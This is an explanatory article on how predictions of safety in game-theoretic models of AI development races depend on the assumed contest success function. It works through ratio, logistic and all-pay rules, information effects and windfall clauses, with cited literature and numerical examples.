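# How AI race safety predictions depend on the assumed contest success function

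## What a contest success function does in a model of an AI race

A contest success function is a rule that turns competitors' efforts into each one's probability of winning or share of the prize. Economists developed such rules to study lobbying, war and lawsuits. Researchers have since applied them to AI races, in which developers of artificial intelligence can get ahead by taking less care over safety, but doing so can cause a disaster for everyone. A model of such a race predicts how much safety the developers will give up, and much of that prediction depends on which contest success function the modeller picks.

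AI developers have themselves voiced the worry behind these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. One obstacle, described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that a firm that slows down has to fear that its competitors will not.

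### The parts of a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later authors have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. A team with capability 2.0 scores 1.0 if it takes every precaution and 1.2 if it chooses a safety level of 0.8. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with safety 0.8 runs a 20% risk of disaster.

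The payoffs represent how badly a team wants to win. Armstrong and colleagues set a team's own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers that outcome no better than a disaster.

Other papers use different notation for much the same quantity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, gives the safe loser a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, sets disaster at −1, a safe loss at 0 and a win at π, which is equivalent to an enmity of π/(1 + π) on the 0-to-1 scale. When π = 0, winning is worth no more than losing safely, so it doesn't justify any added risk. Polborn illustrates this case with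 Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind with a runaway nuclear reaction.

The hazard rule is a separate assumption about whose carelessness causes a disaster, so two models with the same contest success function can still make different predictions about safety. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, because only the winner's AI gets built. Polborn assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that the least restrained developer sets the risk for all. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start with the winner's safety alone and then let the loser's count for up to half. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the hazard from every lab's research.

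To derive a prediction from these assumptions, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a race might reach one gradually, as each team reduces its safety a little, then reduces it further in response to the others, until no team wants to go lower. This outcome may not be good for anyone, since every developer may prefer a safer race but have no reason to slow down alone.

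In a pure equilibrium, each developer settles on one level of safety. Some contests have no pure equilibrium. If the slightest lead wins everything, each developer may want to get just ahead of the other until the prize no longer justifies racing. One then drops back, the other can ease off, and the cycle starts again. The equilibrium in such a contest is mixed, meaning that each developer chooses its safety level at random, with probabilities that leave its rivals nothing to gain by switching.

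### The four functions

Write k₁ and k₂ for the performance of two developers, and p₁ for the first developer's chance of winning. The ratio form is

p₁ = k₁ᵐ / (k₁ᵐ + k₂ᵐ)

where m is a positive number that the modeller sets. The odds between the two developers are the ratio of their performances raised to the power m. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this rule to the study of rent-seeking, which is spending on the pursuit of favours, such as a government licence, instead of on producing anything. His essay of 1980, *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2001), is the reason many authors call the ratio form the Tullock function.

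With m = 1 the formula becomes the lottery contest:

p₁ = k₁ / (k₁ + k₂)

Each competitor's chance of winning now equals its share of the total effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates this with two political parties that buy advertising before an election. If neither party buys any, each has a 50% chance of winning.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio. His formula for the difference form is a logistic curve:

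p₁ = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(m·(k₂ − k₁)))

Hirshleifer was thinking of wars, among other conflicts. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything at all, whereas under the logistic form it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. The logistic form also works with negative inputs, which the ratio form does not, and this matters because capability minus safety can be negative.

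The all-pay rule leaves nothing to chance except a tie:

p₁ = 1 if k₁ > k₂; ½ if k₁ = k₂; 0 if k₁ < k₂

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team is certain to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe this rule as the limit of the ratio form as the power grows without bound. The logistic form has the same limit.

Now take two developers with equal capability of 2.0. One keeps safety at 1.0 and performs at 1.0. The other lets safety slip to 0.8 and performs at 1.2. The less careful developer's chance of winning is:

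| Function | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form (m = 1 is the lottery contest) | 54.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% |
| Logistic difference form | 55.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| All-pay rule (no m) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ratio and logistic rows look alike only because both performances are close to 1. If both developers gain nine units of capability, they perform at 10.0 and 10.2. With m = 5, the logistic form still gives the faster one a 73.1% chance of winning, since the gap is still 0.2, but the ratio form gives it 52.5%. If the original performances instead double to 2.0 and 2.4, the ratio form stays at 71.3% and the logistic form rises to 88.1%.

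With more than two developers, the denominator of the ratio and logistic formulas gains one term for each additional rival. Hirshleifer noted that p₁ in either formula can also stand for a share of the prize, which suits a market divided among several AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh use this interpretation in their leading example, where each firm's stream of profit is its share of a prize.

Modellers of AI races could borrow these functions from existing work. Jia and colleagues list uses in advertising, patent races, litigation, sport and political campaigns. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for using one in a technology race because research involves luck, so a weaker team may make the discovery first. They argue that a rule under which the best performer always wins assumes perfect knowledge of how research and development will go. They chose the logistic form because they wanted the size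 of the gap in capability to matter.

### Decisiveness

The number m measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer calls it the "mass effect parameter". Polborn writes it as α in the ratio form, and Gan writes it as κ in the logistic form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* divides the lead by a measure of technological uncertainty, σ, so its decisiveness is 1/σ. When decisiveness is zero, everyone has the same chance whatever they do. When it is very high, the leader is almost certain to win and the contest approaches the all-pay rule.

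Emery-Xu and colleagues connect decisiveness to how well developers understand the steps that remain. It is low when they must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and no one knew how much progress an additional investment would produce. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. They read this as a rise in decisiveness, though they concede that the parameter is difficult to quantify.

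Values of m from different models are not directly comparable. In the ratio form m is a pure number, but in the logistic form it multiplies a gap, so its units depend on how the gap is measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure the gap in capability net of safety. Gan measures it in months between arrival dates. His baseline κ of 0.075 per month is much smaller than the values in the table, but it means that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

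### Two meanings of "all-pay" and of "lottery"

The word "all-pay" comes from auctions in which every bidder pays, including those who lose. Some authors use it for any contest with sunk costs. Hirshleifer's ratio-form contests are all-pay in that sense, since he deducts each side's effort from its payoff whether it wins or not. Under the narrower all-pay rule, the competitor with the highest performance is certain to win, and losers do not recover what they spent or risked.

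In models of an AI race, teams often compete by giving up safety instead of spending money, and whether a losing team can be harmed by its own risk-taking depends on the model's hazard rule. Under the rule used by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that cuts its precautions and loses endangers nobody, because its AI is never built, so the risk can hurt the team only if it wins. In Polborn's model, recklessness can bring disaster on a developer even when it would have lost the contest, although the contest success function is the ratio form, which gives a developer who is behind a chance of winning.

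The term "lottery" is just as easy to misread. A lottery contest is the ratio form with power 1, in which more effort gives a better chance of winning. But Jia and colleagues also use "random lottery" for the limit in which the power falls to zero and effort has no influence, and Gan describes the case κ = 0 as a lottery that ignores arrival dates. "Speed-blind prize" is a better name for a prize of that kind. In the example above, the faster developer wins a lottery contest with probability 54.5% and a speed-blind prize with probability 50%, so cutting precautions improves its chances only in the lottery contest.

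### The trade-off that sets the level of safety

A developer cuts safety until the added chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster. The contest success function determines how much each cut raises the chance of winning. Enmity determines how much that increase is worth to the developer, and the hazard rule determines when the developer faces the added risk.

Suppose two developers each have performance of 1.0 and safety of 0.8, so each wins half the time. Enmity is 0.5, and only the winner's safety counts. A win is worth 0.8 on average, because one win in five ends in disaster, and a loss is worth half of that, 0.4. The expected payoff is therefore 0.6. If one developer lowers its safety to 0.79, a win is worth 0.79 to it and a loss is still worth 0.4, so the cut raises its expected payoff only if its chance of winning rises from 50% to more than about 51.3%.

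The contest success function determines whether a small cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning enough to be worthwhile. If the prize is awarded without regard to speed, the chance stays at 50% and the developer does not make the cut. In a lottery contest, or under the logistic form with m = 1, the cut adds about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little. Under the logistic form with m = 10, it adds 2.5 points, which is enough to make the cut worthwhile. Under the all-pay rule, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

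The chance of winning needed to justify the cut depends on the other assumptions. At enmity 1, a chance of just over 50.6% is enough. At enmity 0, no improvement in the odds would justify the cut, because a developer values a rival's safe success as much as its own. If the least careful developer sets the risk for both, the required chance rises to about 51.9%, because the developer that made the cut now suffers from it even when it loses. The same calculation applies to its rival, however. If both make the cut, each again has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI is more dangerous than before.

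## One race worked out under each function

Solving the same race under several contest success functions, with everything else held fixed, shows how much the choice of function matters. The race below is an illustration, not a published result. It takes its payoffs and hazard rule from Armstrong and colleagues, and its logistic version is a special case of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Two developers have the same capability, x, and both know it. Capability is 1 unless stated otherwise. Each developer chooses a safety level, s, which is also the probability that its technology works safely if it wins. Its performance is x − s. On a scale from disaster (0) to its own safe win (1), a developer values its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η is enmity. The numerical examples use η = 0.9, so a rival's safe win is worth 0.1.

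### When a further cut stops paying

The first developer's expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁s₁ + (1 − p₁)(1 − η)s₂

The first term covers the cases in which it wins, and the second covers those in which its rival wins.

Suppose it lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its performance rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by qε, where q is the slope of the contest success function: the extra chance of winning per unit of extra performance. That extra chance replaces a rival's win, worth (1 − η)s₂, with its own win, worth s₁. The gain is therefore qε[s₁ − (1 − η)s₂]. But its own wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it p₁ε. At the best safety level the gain and the cost are equal, and dividing both by ε gives the first-order condition:

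p₁ = q[s₁ − (1 − η)s₂]

Two equal developers choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. The bracket shrinks to ηs, so ½ = qηs, and

s = 1/(2qη)

If the result is above 1, the developers choose full safety. A steeper slope or higher enmity lowers the result. The contest success function affects it only through q.

**Logistic form.** The slope is m·p₁(1 − p₁), which is m/4 when both developers have an even chance. Substituting this for q gives

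s = min(1, 2/(mη))

**Ratio form.** To keep the two parameters apart, let α be the power in the ratio form. The slope is now α·p₁(1 − p₁) divided by the developer's own performance, or α/(4(x − s)) at parity. Substituting gives s = 2(x − s)/(αη). Safety appears on both sides because cutting it changes performance, and performance changes the slope. Collecting the terms gives

s = min(1, 2x/(2 + αη))

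**Speed-blind prize.** The slope is zero, so no cut ever pays and both choose s = 1.

**All-pay rule.** The chance of winning jumps at parity, so there is no slope to substitute. If both developers choose the same positive s, each expects 0.55s. Either one could win for certain by choosing a slightly lower s, and would then expect almost s. Each developer therefore gains by undercutting any shared level above zero, and the only equilibrium is s = 0. Neither gains by raising s from there, because it would lose for certain to a rival whose technology is sure to fail.

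With enmity at 0.9 and capability at 1, the results are:

| Function | Safety of each developer | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-blind prize | 1.00 | 0% | 0.55 |
| Logistic, m = 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.55 |
| Lottery contest (ratio form, α = 1) | 0.69 | 31% | 0.38 |
| Logistic, m = 5 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Ratio form, α = 5 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.17 |
| Logistic, m = 10 | 0.22 | 78% | 0.12 |
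| All-pay rule | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The predicted risk runs from nothing to certain disaster, although the developers, their preferences and the technology are the same in every row.

Under the logistic form, the risk is zero as long as m is no more than 2/η, or about 2.2. The ratio form has no such safe range when capability is 1, for any power above zero. Full safety would leave both developers with a performance of zero, and the smallest cut in safety by one of them would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer found the same contrast in contests over resources. Under the ratio form, peace is never an equilibrium, because if neither side commits anything, either can take the whole prize with minimal effort. Peace can be an equilibrium under the logistic form, as in his numerical example with a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 0.04, where neither side commits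 any resources and each expects half the prize.

### Large deviations

The first-order condition compares a safety level only with nearby levels. A developer might still do better with a large change, such as dropping all precautions or restoring all of them, so the equilibria need a second test.

With m = 10, each developer expects a payoff of 0.122. If one drops its safety from 0.22 to 0, it wins about 90% of the time, but every win is a disaster and its payoff falls to 0.002. If it moves to full safety instead, it almost never wins and receives 0.023, nearly all from its rival's occasional safe success. In the lottery contest, the equilibrium payoff is 0.379, and a developer that switches to no precautions receives 0.016, while one that switches to full safety receives 0.069.

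A general argument covers the levels in between. Hold the rival's safety fixed at s₂ and rewrite the payoff as

U₁ = (1 − η)s₂ + p₁[s₁ − (1 − η)s₂]

Only the product on the right depends on the developer's own choice. Under both the ratio and logistic forms, the logarithms of both factors are concave in s₁ where the bracket is positive, so the product rises to a single peak and then falls. Where the bracket is negative, winning is worth less to the developer than losing, so it would do better with more safety. The first-order condition therefore gives the best choice overall for any value of m or α.

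Many other contests fail this test. In Hirshleifer's own logistic contest, where neither side recovers its effort, win or lose, two sides that value the prize almost equally may have to randomise their effort. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2024) extends that analysis to any number of players. It finds that when luck plays a large or moderate part, at most one player makes any effort in equilibrium, and that when luck plays only a small part, some players randomise.

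The AI race behaves differently because lost safety hurts a developer only if it wins. Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, illustrates the difference between all-pay and winner-pay investments with cities bidding for the Olympic Games. Money that a city spends on persuading the committee is all-pay, because it is gone even if the bid fails. A promise to build new stadiums is winner-pay, because only the host city has to keep it. Lost safety is also winner-pay, so a developer that falls behind avoids no loss by dropping out, and the cycle of overtaking and retreating that leads to randomising never starts.

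When enmity is 1, the payoff becomes p₁s₁, exactly as in a contest for a prize of 1 where the bid is 1 − s₁ and only the winner pays it. Yates (2011) proved in *Winner-pay contests* that such a contest has exactly one pure equilibrium under weak assumptions about the contest success function. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved the same for the logistic race at every positive m and every level of enmity above zero.

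### Functions that agree at parity

The contest success function affects the choice of two equal developers only through its slope at the point where they settle. Any two functions with the same slope there must predict the same safety. Setting the logistic slope, m/4, equal to the ratio slope, α/(4(x − s)), gives the condition for a match:

m = α/(x − s)

In the lottery contest above, each developer performs at 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the matching logistic value of m is 1/0.31, or about 3.2. A logistic race with that m also has a 31% risk of disaster. An observer who saw only this race between equal developers could not tell from their safety levels which function applied.

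The match holds only at that point, however. At a lower enmity of 0.5, the lottery contest and a logistic race with m = 5 both have a risk of 20%. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 31% in the lottery contest and 56% in the logistic race, so a modeller who had calibrated the two functions against each other at 0.5 might wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable.

The two predictions diverge because cutting precautions has diminishing returns under the ratio form but not under the logistic form. As enmity rises, both developers drop precautions and perform at a higher level. A further cut of 0.01 in precautions then raises performance by a smaller proportion, so under the ratio form it improves a developer's odds less. Under the logistic form, it gives the same improvement in the odds at any level of performance.

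### Raising both capabilities

If both developers become more capable by the same amount and the cost of precautions is unchanged, the risk under the logistic form stays at 56% for m = 5 and 78% for m = 10. The capability x does not appear in the formula for s, because adding the same amount to both performances leaves the gap between them unchanged. The all-pay prediction also stays at 100%, because that rule depends only on who is ahead.

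The result is very different under the lottery contest, where raising both capabilities from 1 to 1.2 lowers the risk from 31% to 17%. The risk reaches zero when both capabilities are 1.45, well before they double to 2. With a higher power, the risk falls more slowly but still reaches zero. When α = 5, doubling both capabilities lowers the risk from 69% to 38%, and it reaches zero when both are 3.25.

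This is consistent with the ratio form. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) states that the chance of winning stays the same when both sides' resources are multiplied by the same factor. Doubling capability does not double performance in this race, because full safety still subtracts one unit, which is now smaller relative to capability. Starting from full safety, giving up all precautions doubles the performance of a developer with a capability of 2, but adds only a ninth for a developer with a capability of 10.

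If capability and the performance lost to precautions both double, performance becomes 2x − 2s. Every performance is then twice what it was, so the risk in the lottery contest stays at 31%. In the logistic contest, the same cut in safety now opens a performance gap twice as wide. A race with m = 5 therefore behaves as one with m = 10 did before, and its risk rises from 56% to 78%.

Whether general progress in AI is predicted to make a race safer depends on both the contest success function and whether safety work becomes harder as capability grows. If better chips and algorithms help every developer equally and testing a model takes the same effort as before, predicted danger falls under the lottery contest and stays the same under the logistic form. If the effort of testing instead grows in proportion to capability, predicted danger stays the same under the lottery contest and rises under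 the logistic form.

The linear trade-off between safety and performance is a simplification. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues called it restrictive and pointed to related work in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race becomes safer when capability matters more relative to precautions, but for a different reason. They draw each team's capability at random from a range and then widen the range, which tends to increase the gaps between teams. Under their all-pay rule, when teams know one another's capabilities, the added safety comes from these gaps, so raising every team's capability by the same amount would have no effect on safety.

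### A leader and a laggard

Equal developers are a special case, and the capability gap between developers affects the other functions too. If one developer has a capability of 1.15 and the other 0.85, the gap is 0.3 and the average is still 1, so any change in risk comes from the gap, not from higher average capability.

The first-order condition now has to hold for each developer separately. For the logistic form, write A for the leader and B for the laggard. Since the slope is m·p_A·p_B for both of them, the two conditions simplify to

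1 = m·p_B[s_A − (1 − η)s_B]

1 = m·p_A[s_B − (1 − η)s_A]

Each developer's chance of winning depends on both developers' safety levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that such a pair of equations has no closed-form solution except in the all-pay limit, so the values below are numerical solutions. The last column repeats the risk for two equal developers.

| Function | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster | Risk at parity |
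|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-blind prize | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic, m = 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Lottery contest | 0.81 | 0.58 | 55% | 29% | 31% |
| Logistic, m = 3.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 58% | 27% | 31% |
| Logistic, m = 5 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 63% | 50% | 56% |
| Logistic, m = 10 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Logistic, m = 25 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 86% | 73% | 91% |
| All-pay rule | 0.33 | 0.03 | 100% | 67% | 100% |

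The laggard is the less careful developer in every row except the first. A cut in safety hurts a developer only if it wins, and the laggard wins less often, so it has less to lose from each cut. A gap can therefore create risk as well as reduce it. With m = 2.2, two equal developers would both choose full safety. If one falls behind, it cuts some of its precautions while the leader keeps full safety, and the risk rises from zero to about 5%.

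In the more decisive races the gap lowers the risk, mainly because the leader can be more cautious. Under the all-pay rule, for example, the leader needs only enough speed to make overtaking unattractive. When the leader's safety is 0.33, losing is worth 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.033, to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.033, which would make winning worth slightly less than losing. It therefore has no reason to try, and the leader stays slightly ahead.

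The lottery contest and the logistic form with m = 3.2, which matched at parity, now give different answers. The leader is about equally careful under both, but the laggard is more careless in the lottery contest. Hirshleifer showed that under the logistic form, an extra unit of effort always adds as much to one side's chance of winning as to the other's. Under the ratio form, which the lottery contest uses, it adds more to the laggard's chance because it is a larger proportional gain for the laggard. The laggard is also more likely to win the lottery contest, so its carelessness matters more often. Together, these effects raise the risk from 27% under the logistic form to 29% in the lottery contest.

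When the developers are unequal, greater decisiveness can reduce the risk. With a gap of 0.3, the risk under the logistic form peaks at about 73% when m is near 25, then declines towards the all-pay figure of 67%. Beyond the peak, the laggard wins so rarely that its recklessness adds little to the risk, and eventually the leader becomes more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulations that average over many gaps, where the risk climbs steeply with m and then declines slightly once m passes 20.

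How much a gap between the developers reduces risk also depends heavily on the function. A gap of 0.3 removes a third of the risk under the all-pay rule, but less than two percentage points in the lottery contest. A policy that helped a leading developer pull further ahead would therefore look valuable under the all-pay rule and almost pointless in the lottery contest.

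## All-pay races, in which the leader always wins

The worked race above borrowed its payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues but gave both developers fixed capabilities. Their own model uses the all-pay rule and draws each developer's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Their most surprising finding is that the risk of disaster is lowest when the developers know nothing about these draws.

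The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with precautions. Full precautions always reduce performance by one unit. If μ is 0.1, a developer can make up any capability deficit by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, the average capability gap between two developers is more than 3, so cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

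### Three levels of information

Suppose that nobody knows any developer's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. Two developers in this position face the same choice and settle on the same safety level. If one of them then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that the cut carries it past its rival. The slope q is therefore 1/μ. Substituting this into the earlier formula, s = 1/(2qη), gives

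s = min(1, μ/(2η))

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. Its safety level is then

s(x) = min(1, x/(1 + η))

More capable developers are safer. A developer near the top of the capability range expects to win anyway, so cutting safety would make many of its likely wins more dangerous. A developer near the bottom rarely wins, so the same cut does it little harm. The more capable developer still wins, because it gives up only part of its advantage for safety.

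If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) · min(1, Δ/η)

As in the worked race, the leader keeps just enough speed to make overtaking unattractive. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard gets (1 − η)s from losing and would get slightly less than s − Δ from overtaking. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/η, and the leader chooses the highest such level.

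Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's safety level. Emery-Xu and colleagues derived the laggard's by letting decisiveness grow without bound in their logistic race. Unless the gap is wide enough for the leader to take every precaution, the laggard performs almost as well as the leader and would overtake if the leader took more care. The laggard's own technology causes no disasters because the laggard never wins, but its presence makes the race dangerous by forcing the leader to hurry.

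### How knowing that a rival is close raises the risk

The table below shows the risk of disaster in three races with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 2. The last row averages the risk over all possible pairs of capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Capabilities | Neither known | Each knows its own | Both public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 21% | 89% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
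| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0% | 84% | 78% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Publishing developers' capabilities makes a race more dangerous when they are close and safer when one is far ahead. A developer with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own strength can be fairly careful, because most possible rivals are weaker. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.4, it has to cut its safety from 0.79 to 0.11 to stay ahead. If it learns instead that its rival's capability is 0.5, it can take every precaution and still win.

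The average risk depends on how often each kind of race occurs. When capabilities are public, the risk exceeds 50% if the gap between them is below 0.45, which happens in 40% of races. When each developer knows only its own capability, the risk exceeds 50% only if both capabilities are below 0.95, which happens in 23% of races. Doubling μ to 4 reduces these shares to 21% and 6%. Two developers are much less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues show that as μ grows, the average risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ with public information but 1/μ² with private information.

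With μ at 1 and enmity still at 0.9, however, the average risk is 44% with no information, 65% with private information and 63% with public information. Public information is safer than private information whenever μ is below about 1.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information can also become the safer of the two when the contest is less decisive, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins. In the original model, having no information is never worse than either alternative.

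Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm. They suggest that developers share what they know about their capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical examples. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The launch showed that the United States was behind, but only slightly, and he changed course. An American launch attempt failed that December, and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.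 They also suggest that knowing the gap between rivals would have calmed the race for the atomic bomb, quoting Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Sputnik was also a blow to American prestige, which could explain the hurry without any calculation about the size of the gap. The examples show that governments changed their priorities, but not how much extra accident risk they accepted.

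### The cliff

As the worked race showed, equal developers end up taking no precautions under the all-pay rule, because a tiny cut in safety brings a large gain in expected payoff. If two developers both have a safety level of 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, one that cuts its safety by a millionth raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to almost 0.8.

A forum post of November 2018, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, criticised this feature. Its author, who had done much of the work with Nuño Sempere, started from a race in which two developers with equal resources each divide them between safety and capabilities, and the one that spends more on capabilities wins. Each developer's payoff therefore jumps at the point where both spend the same amount on capabilities. The post sums up the problem as "finite always beats infinitesimal". Its author found only afterwards that the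 model of Armstrong and colleagues has a similar jump.

The post objects to two assumptions behind the cliff, because a developer that puts less into capabilities might get lucky and finish first, and no laboratory can move a ten-billionth of a researcher's effort from safety to capabilities. Relaxing either assumption makes the prediction less extreme. If the two developers in the example could change their safety only in steps of 0.1, they would undercut each other from full safety down to 0.4 and then stop. A developer that cut further, to 0.3, would be certain to win, but winning would then be worth only 0.3, the same as its expected payoff if both stay at 0.4.

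The post keeps effort continuous and makes the chance of winning change smoothly instead. It then finds that a developer should move resources from safety to capabilities only if

(relative fall in safety) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

This restates the first-order condition from the worked race. Under the all-pay rule, the smallest safety cut by one of two equal developers doubles its chance of winning. The left-hand side is therefore close to zero, and the cut benefits that developer at any enmity above zero.

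Smoothing does not always favour caution. The post also considers a reckless rival that is likely to win and likely to cause a disaster. As the developer lowers its safety to the rival's level, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half. A reader corrected the post's calculation, and the author agreed that the developer should start cutting safety if its initial chance of winning is below one quarter. This holds even at zero enmity, because the developer wants to keep the more dangerous technology from being built.

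The cliff also helps to explain the information result. In a comment on the post, the writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, said the result had been puzzling until the post pointed out the discontinuity. If developers take risks because of a sudden jump in the chance of winning, anything that smooths the jump should make the race safer, and ignorance smooths it. The commenter argued that real races mostly lack such jumps, because nobody knows who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. Better information about rivals would then probably do little harm.

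The formulas support this explanation. When nobody knows any capability, the slope is 1/μ, the same as in a logistic race between equals with m = 4/μ. Private information makes the contest steeper because more capable developers give up some of their speed for safety, which bunches performances together. At an enmity of 0.9, and as long as nobody reaches full safety, performances cover slightly less than half the range that capabilities do, so a developer that makes the same cut in safety overtakes about twice as many possible rivals. With public information, the slope is replaced by a cliff, where the chance of winning jumps as soon as a developer takes the lead.

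But the cliff can also protect safety. In the race between developers with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.5, the leader takes every precaution because it is certain to win anyway. If luck gave the laggard a real chance, the leader might have to give up some safety, and the laggard's carelessness would start to matter. The effect of removing the cliff therefore depends on how often developers are close in capability.

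The model's advice about windfall clauses depends on the cliff much less than its advice about secrecy does. Under a windfall clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues used the model to study this promise, which makes winning less valuable relative to losing and so acts like a reduction in enmity. Suppose developers pledge half of the prize and consider its charitable use 20% as bad as a disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, an enmity of 0.9 is then equivalent to one of 0.5. When μ is 2 and capabilities are public, the average risk falls from 38% to 23%. Lower enmity also reduces risk under the ratio and logistic forms, unless the developers already choose full safety.

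### Why bidders randomise and these developers do not

An all-pay auction also gives the prize to the highest bidder, but it has no pure equilibrium when the bidders know one another's valuations. Hillman and Samet give a short proof in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (1987). Nobody would make a positive bid that is sure to lose, because bidding nothing would be cheaper, so all positive bids must be equal. If only one bidder makes a positive bid, that bidder could bid slightly less and still win. If several do, any of them could bid slightly more and win outright. If nobody bids, anyone could win with a tiny bid.

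The bidders have to randomise instead. With two bidders and a prize worth V to each, both choose a bid between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/V and costs b, so every bid in that range has zero expected profit and neither bidder can do better than choosing at random. Together they spend V on average, the full value of the prize.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, found that differences in valuation discourage bidders who value the prize less from taking part. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, restate the exact equilibrium and extend the analysis to tied valuations. If the prize is worth 1 to one bidder, 0.8 to another and less to everyone else, only the top two compete. The bidder with the higher valuation bids at random between 0 and 0.8. The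 other bids nothing 20% of the time and otherwise bids at random over the same range. The higher-valuation bidder's expected profit is 0.2, and the other's is zero. Baye and colleagues note that a higher valuation can also represent greater ability, so the result also applies to contests between stronger and weaker competitors.

*The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) compares all-pay auctions with auctions in which only the winner pays, for two bidders who know each other's valuations. In the winner-pay auction, the stronger bidder bids 0.8, the most the weaker would pay, and wins if ties go to the stronger side. Its profit is again 0.2. The paper shows that the two formats give bidders the same expected profits under a wide range of conditions, even though bids are random in the all-pay auction and can be fixed in the winner-pay one.

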